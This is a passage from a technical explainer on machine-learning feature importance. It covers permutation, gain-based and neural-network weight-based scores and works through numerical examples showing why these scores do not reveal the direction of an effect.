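A coefficient of +1/3 or −1/3 and a variance of 0.24 again give 0.0533. This matches the Gini importance exactly here because each model makes a single split and the error is measured on the training patients.

Permutation importance is sign-invariant for any model and any measure of error, because a mirrored model gives every patient the same predictions as the original, before and after the same shuffle. The error measure still affects the size of the score. If we counted wrong yes-or-no classifications instead of squared errors, exercise would score 0, because both of its predicted risks are below 50%, so shuffling never changes the predicted class.

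In Strobl and colleagues' simulation, permutation importance did much better than Gini importance at identifying the one informative feature among five. When the probability of the event was 30% or 70%, depending on that feature's value, permutation importance ranked the feature first in 93% of runs with an ordinary forest and in 99% with cforest and sampling without replacement. When the probabilities were 45% and 55%, it did so in 19% and 37% of runs, compared with 20% for picking a feature at random. The useless features' scores averaged about zero, but they varied more when a feature had many categories, so a useless feature could still come first in a single run.

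### What goes wrong when features are correlated

Shuffling a feature breaks its link to the outcome, but also its links to the other features. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, yet the predictions for them affect the importance score.

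One simulation had 2,000 cases and ten features, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

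The size of the problem depends on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, used several models to predict Boston house values. In a regression with interactions, shuffling a zoning feature raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. A shuffle that kept the new data close to the real data gave a score of 0.72. Their random forest was much less affected, because a forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data and so cannot go far out of range.

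*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) shows that correlated features also gain an advantage while the trees are growing. A feature with no effect of its own can look useful if it is correlated with an influential feature, at least until the tree has split on the influential one. For example, hospitals with more surgical complications have higher death rates, but the association disappears among patients who were equally ill. If the forest had used the complication rate in place of severity of illness, ordinary shuffling would give the complication rate a positive importance score.

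Their solution, conditional permutation, shuffles a feature only among similar patients. The method groups patients by the cut-offs that a tree used for the correlated features, then shuffles the feature's values within each group. It would then swap complication rates only between patients with similar severity of illness.

In one simulation, two correlated features had coefficients of +5 and two uncorrelated features had coefficients of −5. All four should get equal scores, since their coefficients differ only in sign. Ordinary permutation greatly overrated the correlated features, while conditional permutation gave all four nearly equal scores. Conditional permutation still showed some bias in favor of correlated features with small or zero coefficients.

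A conditional score measures only the information that the other features do not supply. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct values for Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature example. A feature with a weight of 1 has a score of 0.167 when it is independent of the others. The same feature, with the same effect on the outcome, has a conditional score of 0.033 when its correlation with another feature is 0.9, because the other feature already carries about four fifths of its information.

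Their own method rescales each feature to follow a bell curve, predicts it from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors, and converts the results back to the original scale. They prove that the new data have the same distribution as the original data if the features follow a Gaussian copula, a particular pattern of dependence. In tests, the scores from linear regression and neural networks were close to the correct ones, while those from random forests varied more.

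Another option is to remove the feature and retrain the model. This avoids creating impossible patients, but it can hide a feature's importance. If the records contain age in two identical columns, removing either one barely reduces accuracy, so both score about zero even though the model depends on age. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of correlated features together and then retraining.

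All these alternatives take more work, because conditional permutation requires a description of how each feature depends on the others, and removal requires a new model for every feature. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) states this requirement in its subtitle, "variable importance requires at least one more model". None of the alternatives recovers the direction of an effect. For linear regression, Hooker and Mentch prove that the conditional and retraining scores still depend on the square of the coefficient, so they do not show its sign.

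The higher scores that correlated features receive may or may not be a bias, depending on the purpose, according to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010). In genetics, high scores for several correlated markers may help researchers find the part of the genome that matters. The paper also reports that ordinary permutation importance is unbiased when no feature is related to the outcome.

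### What a negative score means

Permutation scores and held-out Gini scores can be negative. A negative score means that the feature did not help the model predict the held-out outcomes, though readers used to regression coefficients may take it to mean lower risk.

For a model with one yes-or-no feature, the expected permutation score with squared error is

2 × share coded 1 × share coded 0 × difference in predicted risk × difference in observed event rate

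On the training patients, the predicted and observed differences in risk are equal in both the smoking and exercise models, so each feature scores 0.0533. On new patients, the two differences may not match. Suppose the exercise model predicts a risk 33 percentage points lower for people who exercise, but in a new sample their event rate is 5 points higher than everyone else's. The score is then 0.48 × (−0.33) × 0.05, or about −0.008. Smoking also scores about −0.008 if the model predicts a risk 33 points higher for smokers but the new smokers' event rate is 5 points lower. A feature that lowers predicted risk gets a positive score as long as new patients with that feature also have a lower event rate.

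Most negative scores are small and come from chance, because the scores of irrelevant features scatter around zero. Parr and colleagues added a column of random numbers to data on apartment rents. The forest predicted better when they retrained it without that column, so the column's score was negative.

A feature with a negative score may still be related to the outcome. On the Titanic data, Loecher found that a held-out score with a strong penalty for overfitting undervalued age, because the many splits on age that failed on the out-of-bag passengers outweighed the good ones. A reasonable test before dropping such a feature is to retrain the forest without it and see whether it predicts new cases any worse.

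## What do the rankings from boosted trees measure?

Rankings from boosted trees are usually based on one of three quantities. Gain is the fall in training loss from the splits on a feature, split count is the number of those splits, and cover is the number of patients who reach them. The three can rank the same model's features differently, and none shows the direction of an effect.

### Trees that correct earlier trees

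The *Introduction to Boosted Trees* for XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, explains that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model, a collection of trees, and differ only in how the trees are trained. Boosting fits each new tree to the error left by the earlier trees, which stay unchanged.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out the general procedure. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a heart attack, it works as follows:

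1. Give every patient the same starting prediction, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the overall event rate.
2. Calculate each patient's residual, which is the outcome, 0 or 1, minus the current predicted risk.
3. Grow a small tree that predicts the residuals.
4. Choose a value for each leaf that reduces the loss for the patients in it, and add a fraction of that value to their log-odds.
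5. Return to step 2, often several hundred times.

If the model starts by predicting a 30% risk for every patient, those who had a heart attack have a residual of +0.7 and the others have −0.3. The next tree splits on features that separate the two groups. In his examples with real data, Friedman added only a tenth of each leaf value, so the model needed many trees.

### Friedman's relative influence

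The rankings go back to a score in the same paper, relative influence. Friedman first defined it for a smooth model:

influence of a feature = √( average squared slope of the prediction × variance of the feature )

A tree's predictions change in steps and have no slope, so Friedman needed a substitute for slope. He used a measure that Breiman and three colleagues had proposed for single trees in 1984, the total improvement in squared error from all the splits on a feature. Friedman averaged this total over the boosted trees and took the square root. The calculation resembles the one for a random forest, but it counts only how much each tree reduces the error left by earlier trees.

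Friedman admitted that the argument for this substitute was purely heuristic, and tested it on data generated from a known formula. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, with coefficients that alternated in sign, plus noise as strong as the signal. The table shows each feature's average influence over ten random samples, scaled so that the largest is 100.

| Coefficient | +10 | −9 | +8 | −7 | +6 | −5 | +4 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
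|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence | 100.0 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 51.7 | 40.3 | 31.3 | 22.2 | 13.0 |

The ranking was correct in all ten samples, and the averages were within about 3 points of the true relative sizes. This was an easy test, since the features were uncorrelated and did not interact. But the scores do not show that five of the coefficients are negative.

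A feature with twice the coefficient of another gives about four times the total improvement in squared error but about twice the relative influence, because relative influence is the square root of that improvement. Taking the square root doesn't change the rankings, but a feature that is "four times as important" as another in one program may be "twice as important" in another.

When a model predicts several possible outcomes, a feature can have a separate influence score for each outcome. If the outcomes are death from heart disease, death from cancer and survival, a feature's score for cancer shows how well it separates cancer deaths from the other two outcomes, but not whether high values of the feature make a cancer death more likely.

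Friedman also considered closely associated features, which can hide each other's influence. He argued that this is less of a problem in boosting than in a single tree, because features have many more chances to be chosen. However, if the software always breaks ties in favor of the first column, the extra chances do not help an exact copy of a feature in a later column.

### The gain formula

XGBoost extends the idea to other loss functions by using two numbers for each patient. The gradient g is the slope of the loss as the patient's current prediction changes, and the curvature h is the rate at which that slope changes. For a yes-or-no outcome with the usual logistic loss, they are

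g = predicted risk − outcome

h = predicted risk × (1 − predicted risk)

The gradient is the residual with its sign reversed. Write G for the sum of the gradients in a leaf and H for the sum of the curvatures. The best value for the leaf is then

leaf value = −G / (H + λ)

where λ is a penalty that pulls leaf values toward zero. A positive leaf value raises the predicted risk of the patients in the leaf, and a negative one lowers it. The gain from splitting a leaf into a left and a right part is

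gain = ½ × [ G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

where γ is a fixed charge for the extra leaf. XGBoost uses this formula to choose its splits, so the scores are a by-product of training, like Gini importance in a forest.

The earlier example of 100 patients, 30 of whom had a heart attack, shows where the sign disappears. Suppose the starting risk is 0.3 and both penalties are zero. Every patient then has a curvature of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. At a risk of 0.3, we would expect 12 heart attacks among the 40 smokers, but they had 20, so their G is 12 − 20 = −8.

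| | Smoking | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| G, patients coded 1 | 12 − 20 = −8 | 12 − 4 = +8 |
| G, patients coded 0 | 18 − 10 = +8 | 18 − 26 = −8 |
| H, patients coded 1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| H, patients coded 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Leaf value, patients coded 1 | +0.95 | −0.95 |
| Leaf value, patients coded 0 | −0.63 | +0.63 |
| Gain | ½ × (64/8.4 + 64/12.6) = 6.35 | ½ × (64/8.4 + 64/12.6) = 6.35 |

Adding the full leaf values to the log-odds raises the predicted risk of smokers from 30% to 53% and lowers that of people who exercise to 14%. The leaf values therefore show the direction. The gain does not, because −8 and +8 have the same square. (The gain is an approximation. The actual fall in the logistic loss is 6.20 for smoking.)

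Without penalties, the formula can be rearranged as

gain = ½ × H_L × H_R / (H_L + H_R) × (difference between the two leaf values)²

This is a squared difference, like the one in Gini importance. For a first split like this one, the gain is the fall in Gini impurity multiplied by a constant. When λ is above zero, the rearrangement no longer holds exactly, but swapping the left and right sides still doesn't change the gain. With λ = 1, for example, both features have a gain of 5.76.

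A single leaf value isn't enough to establish direction either. After the first tree, the predicted risks are 53% for smokers and 19% for non-smokers, slightly above the true rates of 50% and 17%. If the second tree also splits on smoking, its leaf values are −0.11 for smokers and −0.12 for non-smokers. The smokers' leaf is negative even though the model predicts more heart attacks for smokers. To find the direction, an analyst has to add up each group's leaf values from both trees and compare the totals.

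The two features are also no longer tied after the second tree. Its split on smoking has a gain of only 0.0007, while a second split on exercise in the other model has a gain of 0.15. The gains differ because the gap between 10% and 43% is wider in log-odds than the gap between 17% and 50%. This difference doesn't show the direction of either effect, because recoding exercise as inactivity would leave both gains unchanged.

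A tutorial for ELI5, a library for explaining models, ranks the features of an XGBoost model of survival on the Titanic by gain. The top two are being female and traveling third class. The tutorial notes that we still don't know how the model uses their values to make a prediction. Women were more likely to survive than men, and third-class passengers were less likely to survive than others, but a reader can't learn that from the ranking.

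### Names and defaults in current software

Different programs can use the same word for different scores. The definitions below come from XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, LightGBM's plotting documentation, CatBoost's *Feature importance* and H2O's *Variable Importance*.

| Program | Default score | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (Python, get_score) | Split count, named "weight" | Average gain per split, named "gain"; total gain; average and total cover |
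| LightGBM (Python) | Split count, named "split" | Total gain, named "gain" |
| CatBoost | Size of the changes in prediction, named "PredictionValuesChange" | Change in loss without the feature, named "LossFunctionChange" |
| H2O (its own boosted trees) | Total fall in squared error, scaled from 0 to 1 | |

"Weight" is the most misleading of these names, since it suggests a regression coefficient. In XGBoost's tree models, it is the number of splits that use a feature, so it cannot be negative, but the same option does return coefficients for XGBoost's linear models.

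"Gain" means the average gain per split in XGBoost's Python version and the total gain in LightGBM. The R function described in XGBoost's *Feature importance* instead reports each feature's share of the total gain. That function lists gain, cover and split frequency side by side, as does the R function in LightGBM's *Compute feature importance in a model*. An analyst who switches programs can therefore get a new ranking without changing the model. ELI5 uses average gain by default, so its ranking of an XGBoost model can differ from the one that XGBoost's get_score function returns.

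Split count is never negative, so it can't show the direction of an effect. It also doesn't measure how much gain each split produces. In the smoking model, the second tree raises the split count from 1 to 2 but increases the total gain by only about 0.01%. Features with many values have an advantage here too, because a tree can split on age repeatedly along one path but on smoking status only once.

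Cover also has no sign. LightGBM describes it as a number of observations, while XGBoost weights each patient by the curvature h. The first split on smoking handles all 100 patients, each with a curvature of 0.21, so its cover in XGBoost is 21. Patients whose predicted risk is close to 0% or 100% have little curvature, so they add little to XGBoost's cover. A high cover means a feature's splits handle many patients, whether or not those splits improve the predictions.

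CatBoost's default score compares the leaves on the two sides of each split on a feature. For leaf values v₁ and v₂, with c₁ and c₂ patients, it adds up

c₁ × (v₁ − average)² + c₂ × (v₂ − average)²

where "average" is the weighted average of the two leaf values. With the leaf values from the first tree above, this gives 60.5 for smoking and 60.5 for exercise. CatBoost then scales the scores to add up to 100, which works because they are never negative. The patients' outcomes do not appear in this formula, so the score measures how far a feature moves the predictions, even if it moves some of them the wrong way.

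CatBoost's alternative score, LossFunctionChange, is the default for ranking tasks, such as ordering search results. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the model lacked the feature. CatBoost avoids retraining by removing the feature from the existing trees and averaging the leaves that the feature separated. The score can be negative, which means the same thing as a negative permutation score.

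### Gain can fall when a model relies more on a feature

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that gain and split count can move in the wrong direction when a model changes. They compare two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. The four groups of patients are the same size, and the predictions match the outcomes exactly.

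| | Neither symptom | Fever only | Cough only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Model B is the same as Model A except that it adds 10 points for everyone with a cough. It therefore relies more on cough, so an importance score for cough should be higher in Model B than in Model A.

The tree for Model A splits on fever first. The tree for Model B splits on cough first, because cough now separates the patients better. An earlier version of the paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), explains that gain here means the reduction in mean squared error, so we can calculate it with the formula for a fall in variance:

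- In Model A, the split on fever separates averages of 0 and 40, for a gain of ½ × ½ × 40² = 400. Among the half with fever, the split on cough separates 0 and 80, for a gain of ½ × (½ × ½ × 80²) = 800.
- In Model B, the split on cough separates averages of 0 and 50, for a gain of 625. Among the half with a cough, the split on fever separates 10 and 90, for a gain of 800.

The gain for cough falls from 800 to 625, and its share of the total falls from 67% to 44%. Both trees also split once more on their second feature, in the half of the patients where that feature makes almost no difference. These extra splits affect the split count and the averages. The table includes permutation importance, measured as the rise in mean squared error.

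| Score | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model B | Fever, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 800 | 400 | 625 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average gain per split | 400 | 400 | 625 | 400 |
| Average cover, share of patients | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 |

In Model B, cough should rank above fever, because it adds 10 points for patients without fever and 90 for patients with it, while fever adds 0 points for patients without a cough and 80 for patients with one. Average gain and average cover rank cough first, but total gain and split count rank fever first. Permutation importance also ranks cough first, and it gives the two symptoms equal scores in Model A, where they play identical roles.

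Average gain appears to do well here only because the nearly useless extra splits lower the second feature's average. If the software pruned those splits, each feature would have one split, and the average gain for cough would also fall from 800 to 625.

The scores go wrong because they depend on the order of the splits. Fever and cough interact, and the feature that is split on second gets most of the credit for the interaction, as Scornet found for random forests. Making cough more important moves it to the top of the tree, so fever gets that credit instead. A tree for Model A could equally well split on cough first. The gain for cough would then rise from 400 in Model A to 625 in Model B, but cough would still rank below fever there.

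Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people how they would share the credit in Model A. The participants saw the tree and learned that a person with both symptoms had a risk of 80, compared with an average of 20. They then divided the 60 extra points between the symptoms, most often equally. They were online workers with no particular expertise, and they judged one prediction rather than a whole model. Still, their answers suggest that most people would not expect the order of the splits to matter.

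Lundberg and colleagues conclude that gain and split count do not reliably measure a feature's importance to a whole model. Of the methods they considered, only permutation importance and SHAP values are consistent, meaning that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely more on it.

An example with two small trees shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it changes a real model's feature ranking. A boosted model has hundreds of trees, and some may split on the same two features in opposite orders, which would cancel part of the error. This cancellation is less likely when one feature has a larger average effect, because training then tends to split on that feature first in many trees.

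The scores can disagree on real data. *Census income classification with XGBoost*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, trains one model to predict people's income and ranks the model's features by split count, cover and average gain. It notes that the three rankings "all contradict each other".

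## How is importance read from the weights of a neural network?

Weight-based scores measure how large the connection weights are along the paths that lead from a feature into a neural network. The analyst can compute them from the trained network alone, without patient data or retraining. The two methods most often built into software, Garson's and Gedeon's, first take the absolute value of every weight, so neither can show the direction of an effect. In common implementations, the weights that lead to the output also drop out of the calculation, although direction depends on them.

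### Garson's algorithm in R's caret package

Garson published the algorithm in 1991. The R package caret, which gives many kinds of model a common interface, follows a description of it in a 2003 review by Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek. The package's source code, Max Kuhn's *Calculation of variable importance for regression and classification models*, quotes the review's instructions step by step. For a network with one hidden layer, they are:

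1. At each hidden node, multiply the absolute weight from each feature by the absolute weight from the node to the output.
2. Divide each product by the sum of the products at that node. This gives each feature's share of the node.
3. Add up each feature's shares over all the hidden nodes.
4. Divide by the total for all features, and report the result as a percentage.

The code also contains a test case from the review, with three features and four hidden nodes. The weights below are rounded.

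| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 | To the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | −1.676 | 3.290 | 1.325 | 4.579 |
| Node 2 | −0.519 | −0.229 | −0.255 | −0.488 |
| Node 3 | −4.018 | 2.125 | −0.082 | −5.739 |
| Node 4 | −1.757 | −1.447 | 0.583 | −2.652 |

At node 1, the three products are 7.67, 15.06 and 6.07, which add up to 28.80. Feature 1's share is 7.67 / 28.80, or 26.6%. The same calculation gives the shares at the other nodes.

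| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of node 1 | 26.6% | 52.3% | 21.1% |
| Share of node 2 | 51.7% | 22.8% | 25.4% |
| Share of node 3 | 64.5% | 34.1% | 1.3% |
| Share of node 4 | 46.4% | 38.2% | 15.4% |
| Importance (average share) | 47.3% | 36.9% | 15.8% |

If we reverse the sign of all four weights to the output, any change in a feature that used to raise the prediction now lowers it, and vice versa. The importance scores are still 47.3%, 36.9% and 15.8%, because the first step discards the signs.

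The documentation for NeuralNetTools, another R package that includes the algorithm, warns that the function cannot evaluate the direction of the response. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, a study that extended the algorithm to two hidden layers, gives the same warning.

### The weights to the output cancel out

The second step of caret's version undoes part of the first. In the notation used earlier, wᵢₖ is the weight from feature i to hidden node k, and vₖ is the weight from that node to the output. The share of feature i at node k is

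|wᵢₖ| |vₖ| / (|w₁ₖ| |vₖ| + … + |wₚₖ| |vₖ|) = |wᵢₖ| / (|w₁ₖ| + … + |wₚₖ|)

|vₖ| appears in every term, so it cancels out unless it is exactly zero. The score therefore depends only on the weights between the features and the hidden nodes, and each hidden node counts equally, however little it affects the output.

Suppose a network has two hidden nodes. The first receives only smoking and has an output weight of 3. The second receives only shoe size and has an output weight of 0.001. Shoe size has almost no effect on predicted risk, but each feature supplies 100% of the input to one node, so caret's version gives each a score of 50%.

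The cancellation also explains why, according to caret's documentation, a network that predicts several classes has the same importance scores for each class. The code repeats the calculation for every output, but only the weights to the outputs differ, and these cancel. A network that predicts death from heart disease, death from cancer and survival would therefore produce three identical rankings, even if cholesterol affected only the first outcome.

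In *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019) simplify Garson's formula and note that the weights to the output disappear, which could lead to misunderstandings about what each input contributes. Other papers print the formula at different stages of this simplification. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021) shows the output weight in both the numerator and the denominator, while *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* gives only the weights into the hidden nodes. The code in NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* multiplies by the output weights and then divides them out, as does the code in caret.

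A second version of the algorithm keeps the output weights, by multiplying each share by |vₖ| after the division:

score of feature i ∝ sum, over the hidden nodes, of |vₖ| × |wᵢₖ| / (|w₁ₖ| + … + |wₚₖ|)

Published accounts differ on which version is Garson's own. Ding and colleagues describe the one without output weights as the original, but Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, attribute the one with output weights to Garson. That version also appears in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*. On caret's test case, including the output weights gives 47.6%, 40.7% and 11.7%, which happens to be the same ranking as without them. In the shoe-size example, it reduces the useless feature's score from 50% to 0.03%. A paper that reports "Garson importance" should therefore specify the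 formula.

Including the output weights does not make the score show direction, because the score uses their absolute values. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* prints the formula without absolute-value bars around the output weights. Taken literally, that formula gives 92%, 16% and −8% in the test case. The minus sign does not show the direction of feature 3's effect. If we reverse the sign of every output weight, both the feature's sum and the total it is divided by change sign, so the score is still −8%.

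### Hidden nodes that barely respond

As Mak and Blanning point out, both versions also ignore how strongly each hidden node responds to its inputs. The effect of a feature on the prediction is a product of several slopes, including the slope of g, the function applied to the hidden node's weighted sum. If that sum is very large or very negative, a logistic or tanh curve is almost flat, so the node's value hardly changes when the feature does.

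An example in the NeuralNetTools documentation happens to show how much this can matter. It has two features and two hidden nodes:

| | Constant | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | To the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 13.12 | 1.49 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| Node 2 | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

If the features range from −1 to 1 and g is the logistic function, the weighted sum at node 1 is always above 11, so the node's value is nearly constant, between 0.99999 and 1. Almost all of the features' effects pass through node 2, where their weights are in the ratio 0.19 to 0.16, or 54% to 46%. The algorithm leaves out the constant of 13.12 and bases half of each score on node 1, so the scores are 72% and 28%.

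Mak and Blanning's measure includes the average slope at each hidden node. They tried it on a network trained to predict whether 36 business students would recommend launching a new product. Their measure, Garson's and a third weight-based measure all ranked the company's market position first, but Garson's ranked a different feature second. Logistic regression and two other methods ranked expected growth in demand first. Mak and Blanning could not explain the difference. The comparison can't show which ranking was better, because the network and the other models may have relied on different features.

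The 2003 review by Gevrey and colleagues had a similar limitation. It compared methods on real ecological data, and Olden, Joy and Death objected in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004) that nobody knew the true importance of the variables in those data. So they used simulated data to test Garson's algorithm against a method that keeps the signs of the weights.

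*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), inspired by Garson's algorithm, multiplies the absolute weights along all the paths from a hidden node to the output and proves that the result is an upper limit on how steeply the output can change with that node. The true slope can be much smaller, because later nodes may respond weakly and paths with opposite signs can offset each other. The limit applies only to the size of the slope, so it does not show whether the output rises or falls as the node's value increases.

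### Gedeon's method in H2O

H2O's neural networks have two hidden layers of 200 nodes by default. According to H2O's documentation, *Deep Learning (Neural Networks)*, the software computes feature importance automatically, using a method by Gedeon. The method extends the idea of shares to a second layer of weights:

1. At each node in the first hidden layer, calculate each feature's share of the absolute incoming weights.
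2. At each node in the second hidden layer, calculate each first-layer node's share of the absolute incoming weights.
3. For every path from a feature to a second-layer node, multiply the two shares. Add up the results for each feature.
4. Divide by the largest total, so that the top feature scores 1.

In a small invented network, the first hidden layer has nodes A and B, and the second has nodes C and D. Smoking has 75% of the incoming weight at A and 50% at B, and exercise has the rest. Node A has 50% of the incoming weight at C and 80% at D, and node B has the rest. The total for smoking is

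through C: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

through D: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.700

or 1.325 altogether. Exercise gets the remaining 0.675, so H2O would report scores of 1 for smoking and 0.51 for exercise.

The calculation stops at nodes C and D and does not use the weights from them to the output. Those weights determine whether a high value at each node raises or lowers predicted risk. If we reversed the signs of both weights, all the network's effects would reverse, but the scores would stay the same. If the output weight of D were zero, smoking's 0.700 at D would describe a part of the network that has no influence on the prediction.

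In a network with only one hidden layer, the second set of weights leads to the output. If there is one output, Gedeon's formula matches the version of Garson's algorithm that keeps the output weights. Gedeon's formula still uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of an effect either.

In *Variable importance Deep Learning* (2016), a thread on H2O's discussion forum, a user argued that the result could be totally wrong if the method ignores the deeper layers. A developer confirmed that H2O uses only the first two layers, "for simplicity and speed", but argued that this should still work. If the deep layers make part of the early network unimportant, the developer reasoned, training should change the early weights in response. The developer added that people use the scores more often as a warning that something is wrong than to find out what really matters.

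The way networks are trained weakens the developer's argument. Training changes a weight according to how much the change would reduce the loss. If the later layers ignore a node, changing the weights into it doesn't affect the loss, so training leaves them unchanged. A penalty on large weights would shrink them, but H2O sets its penalties to zero by default.

By default, H2O creates a separate input for each category, plus one for missing values, and gives each input its own score. A ranking may therefore list "smoker" and "non-smoker" as separate rows. If "smoker" ranks higher, that shows only that its weights are larger, not that smoking raises predicted risk.

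### Why the sign of a single weight means nothing

Even before the software removes the signs of the weights, they may not show the direction of a feature's effect. In caret's test case, all four weights from feature 1 are negative, but the output weight is positive for node 1 and negative for the other three nodes. An increase in feature 1 therefore lowers the output through node 1 and raises it through the other three.

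The sign of a weight can even change without any effect on the predictions. Many networks use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Take a hidden node and reverse the sign of every weight into it, along with its constant. Its value changes sign. Then reverse the weight from the node to the output as well, and the two changes cancel:

(−v) × tanh(−(w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ + b)) = v × tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ + b)

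If we reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden tanh node, including its bias, the network still makes the same prediction for every possible patient. A negative weight from smoking to a hidden node is no evidence that smoking lowers risk, because an equivalent network has a positive weight in the same place. We can flip each node independently, so a network with 50 hidden nodes has 2⁵⁰ versions, about a million billion, that differ only in signs. We can also swap whole nodes without changing the predictions. Except in special cases, two tanh networks with one hidden layer of the same size make identical predictions only if they differ only by such flips and swaps.

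The same is true of logistic hidden nodes if we also adjust the output's constant. Since g(−z) = 1 − g(z), the flip shifts the output by a fixed amount, which this adjustment cancels.

H2O's default function, the rectifier, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Flipping signs would change the network's predictions, but we can double a node's constant and all the weights into it, then halve the weights out of it, without changing any prediction. In these networks, the size of a single weight is therefore partly arbitrary too. This rescaling does change Gedeon's scores. Applying it to node A in the example above lowers smoking's share of the total from 66.3% to 62.5%.

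### Units of measurement and random starting weights

Weights also depend on the units of the features. SAS's *Let’s shed some light on the black box* (2014) lists the measurement scales of the inputs among the things that determine a network's weights. Suppose we measure feature 3 in caret's test case in units ten times as large, as when we record age in decades instead of years. Its values become ten times smaller, and weights ten times larger give the same predictions. The scores change completely:

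| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 47.3% | 36.9% | 15.8% |
| Feature 3 in units ten times as large | 25.5% | 17.9% | 56.6% |

After the change of units, the least important feature becomes the most important, even though the network's predictions are exactly the same. Random forests do not have this problem, because the trees can still split the data in the same ways when a feature's units change.

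The usual remedy is to standardize each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which H2O does by default. The weights then don't depend on the choice of units, but they are affected by how common a feature is. If 1% of patients have a certain disease, the standard deviation of that feature is about 0.1, so patients with and without the disease are about ten standard deviations apart. A small standardized weight can therefore produce a large difference in predicted risk for the few patients with the disease.

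Training starts from random weights, and different starts usually lead to different networks with different scores. H2O chooses a new random seed each time by default, and according to its documentation, training on several processor threads is not reproducible unless the user sets it to be. For an ensemble of several networks, caret averages their scores. This makes the ranking more stable, but the averaged scores are still unsigned.

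If a feature has no relation to the outcome, training tends to change its weights very little. Unless a penalty shrinks them, they stay close to their random starting values, and the feature gets a positive importance score that comes mostly from chance.

### Squared weights and the slopes of the prediction

More recent research gives a reason why the first layer of weights contains information about importance at all. Let W₁ be the table of first-layer weights, with a row for each hidden node and a column for each feature. Multiplying this table by itself, written W₁ᵀW₁, gives a new table with a row and a column for each feature. The entry for features i and j is

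wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢₘwⱼₘ

Each diagonal entry, where i and j are the same feature, is the sum of the squared weights that leave that feature. In caret's test case, the diagonal entries are 22.3, 17.5 and 2.2, or 53%, 42% and 5% of their total. Flipping the signs of the weights at a hidden node leaves the whole table unchanged, so the table does not depend on the arbitrary signs of single weights.

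Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that after training, this table is approximately proportional to a second table that describes the predictions. The second table is computed from each patient's gradient, which is the list of slopes of the prediction, one for each feature. Each entry is the product of a pair of slopes, averaged over all patients. This second table is called the average gradient outer product. Researchers call the proposed match the neural feature ansatz, where an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer.

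The diagonal of the second table contains each feature's mean squared slope. Pasternak (2025) explains in *K-Inverse-RFM* that this number can be thought of as the feature's importance. If the ansatz holds, the predictions are sensitive to a feature with large first-layer weights, whether that feature raises or lowers them.

Reversing the model changes the sign of every slope, but the product of two slopes stays the same, so neither table can show direction. A negative off-diagonal entry suggests that two features work in opposite directions, but it does not show which of them raises risk. The combined Gini importance of two correlated features does not show this either.

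Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the match on networks that classify photographs of faces. The correlation between the two tables was 0.970 for detecting neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for stubble and 0.998 for smiles. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tasks with tabular data, the kind that risk models use, and found median correlations above 0.85. For that comparison, they started the first-layer weights near zero and subtracted the starting values before calculating the table. Without these steps, an analyst may find a weaker match.

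One experiment tested whether the tables identify the inputs that matter, using a network that detected lipstick in photographs with 91% accuracy. The diagonals of both tables highlighted the eyes instead of the lips. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while doing the same with the eyes reduced it by 27. The tables had correctly shown what the network relied on, but they could not show whether darker pixels around the eyes made it more or less likely to predict lipstick.

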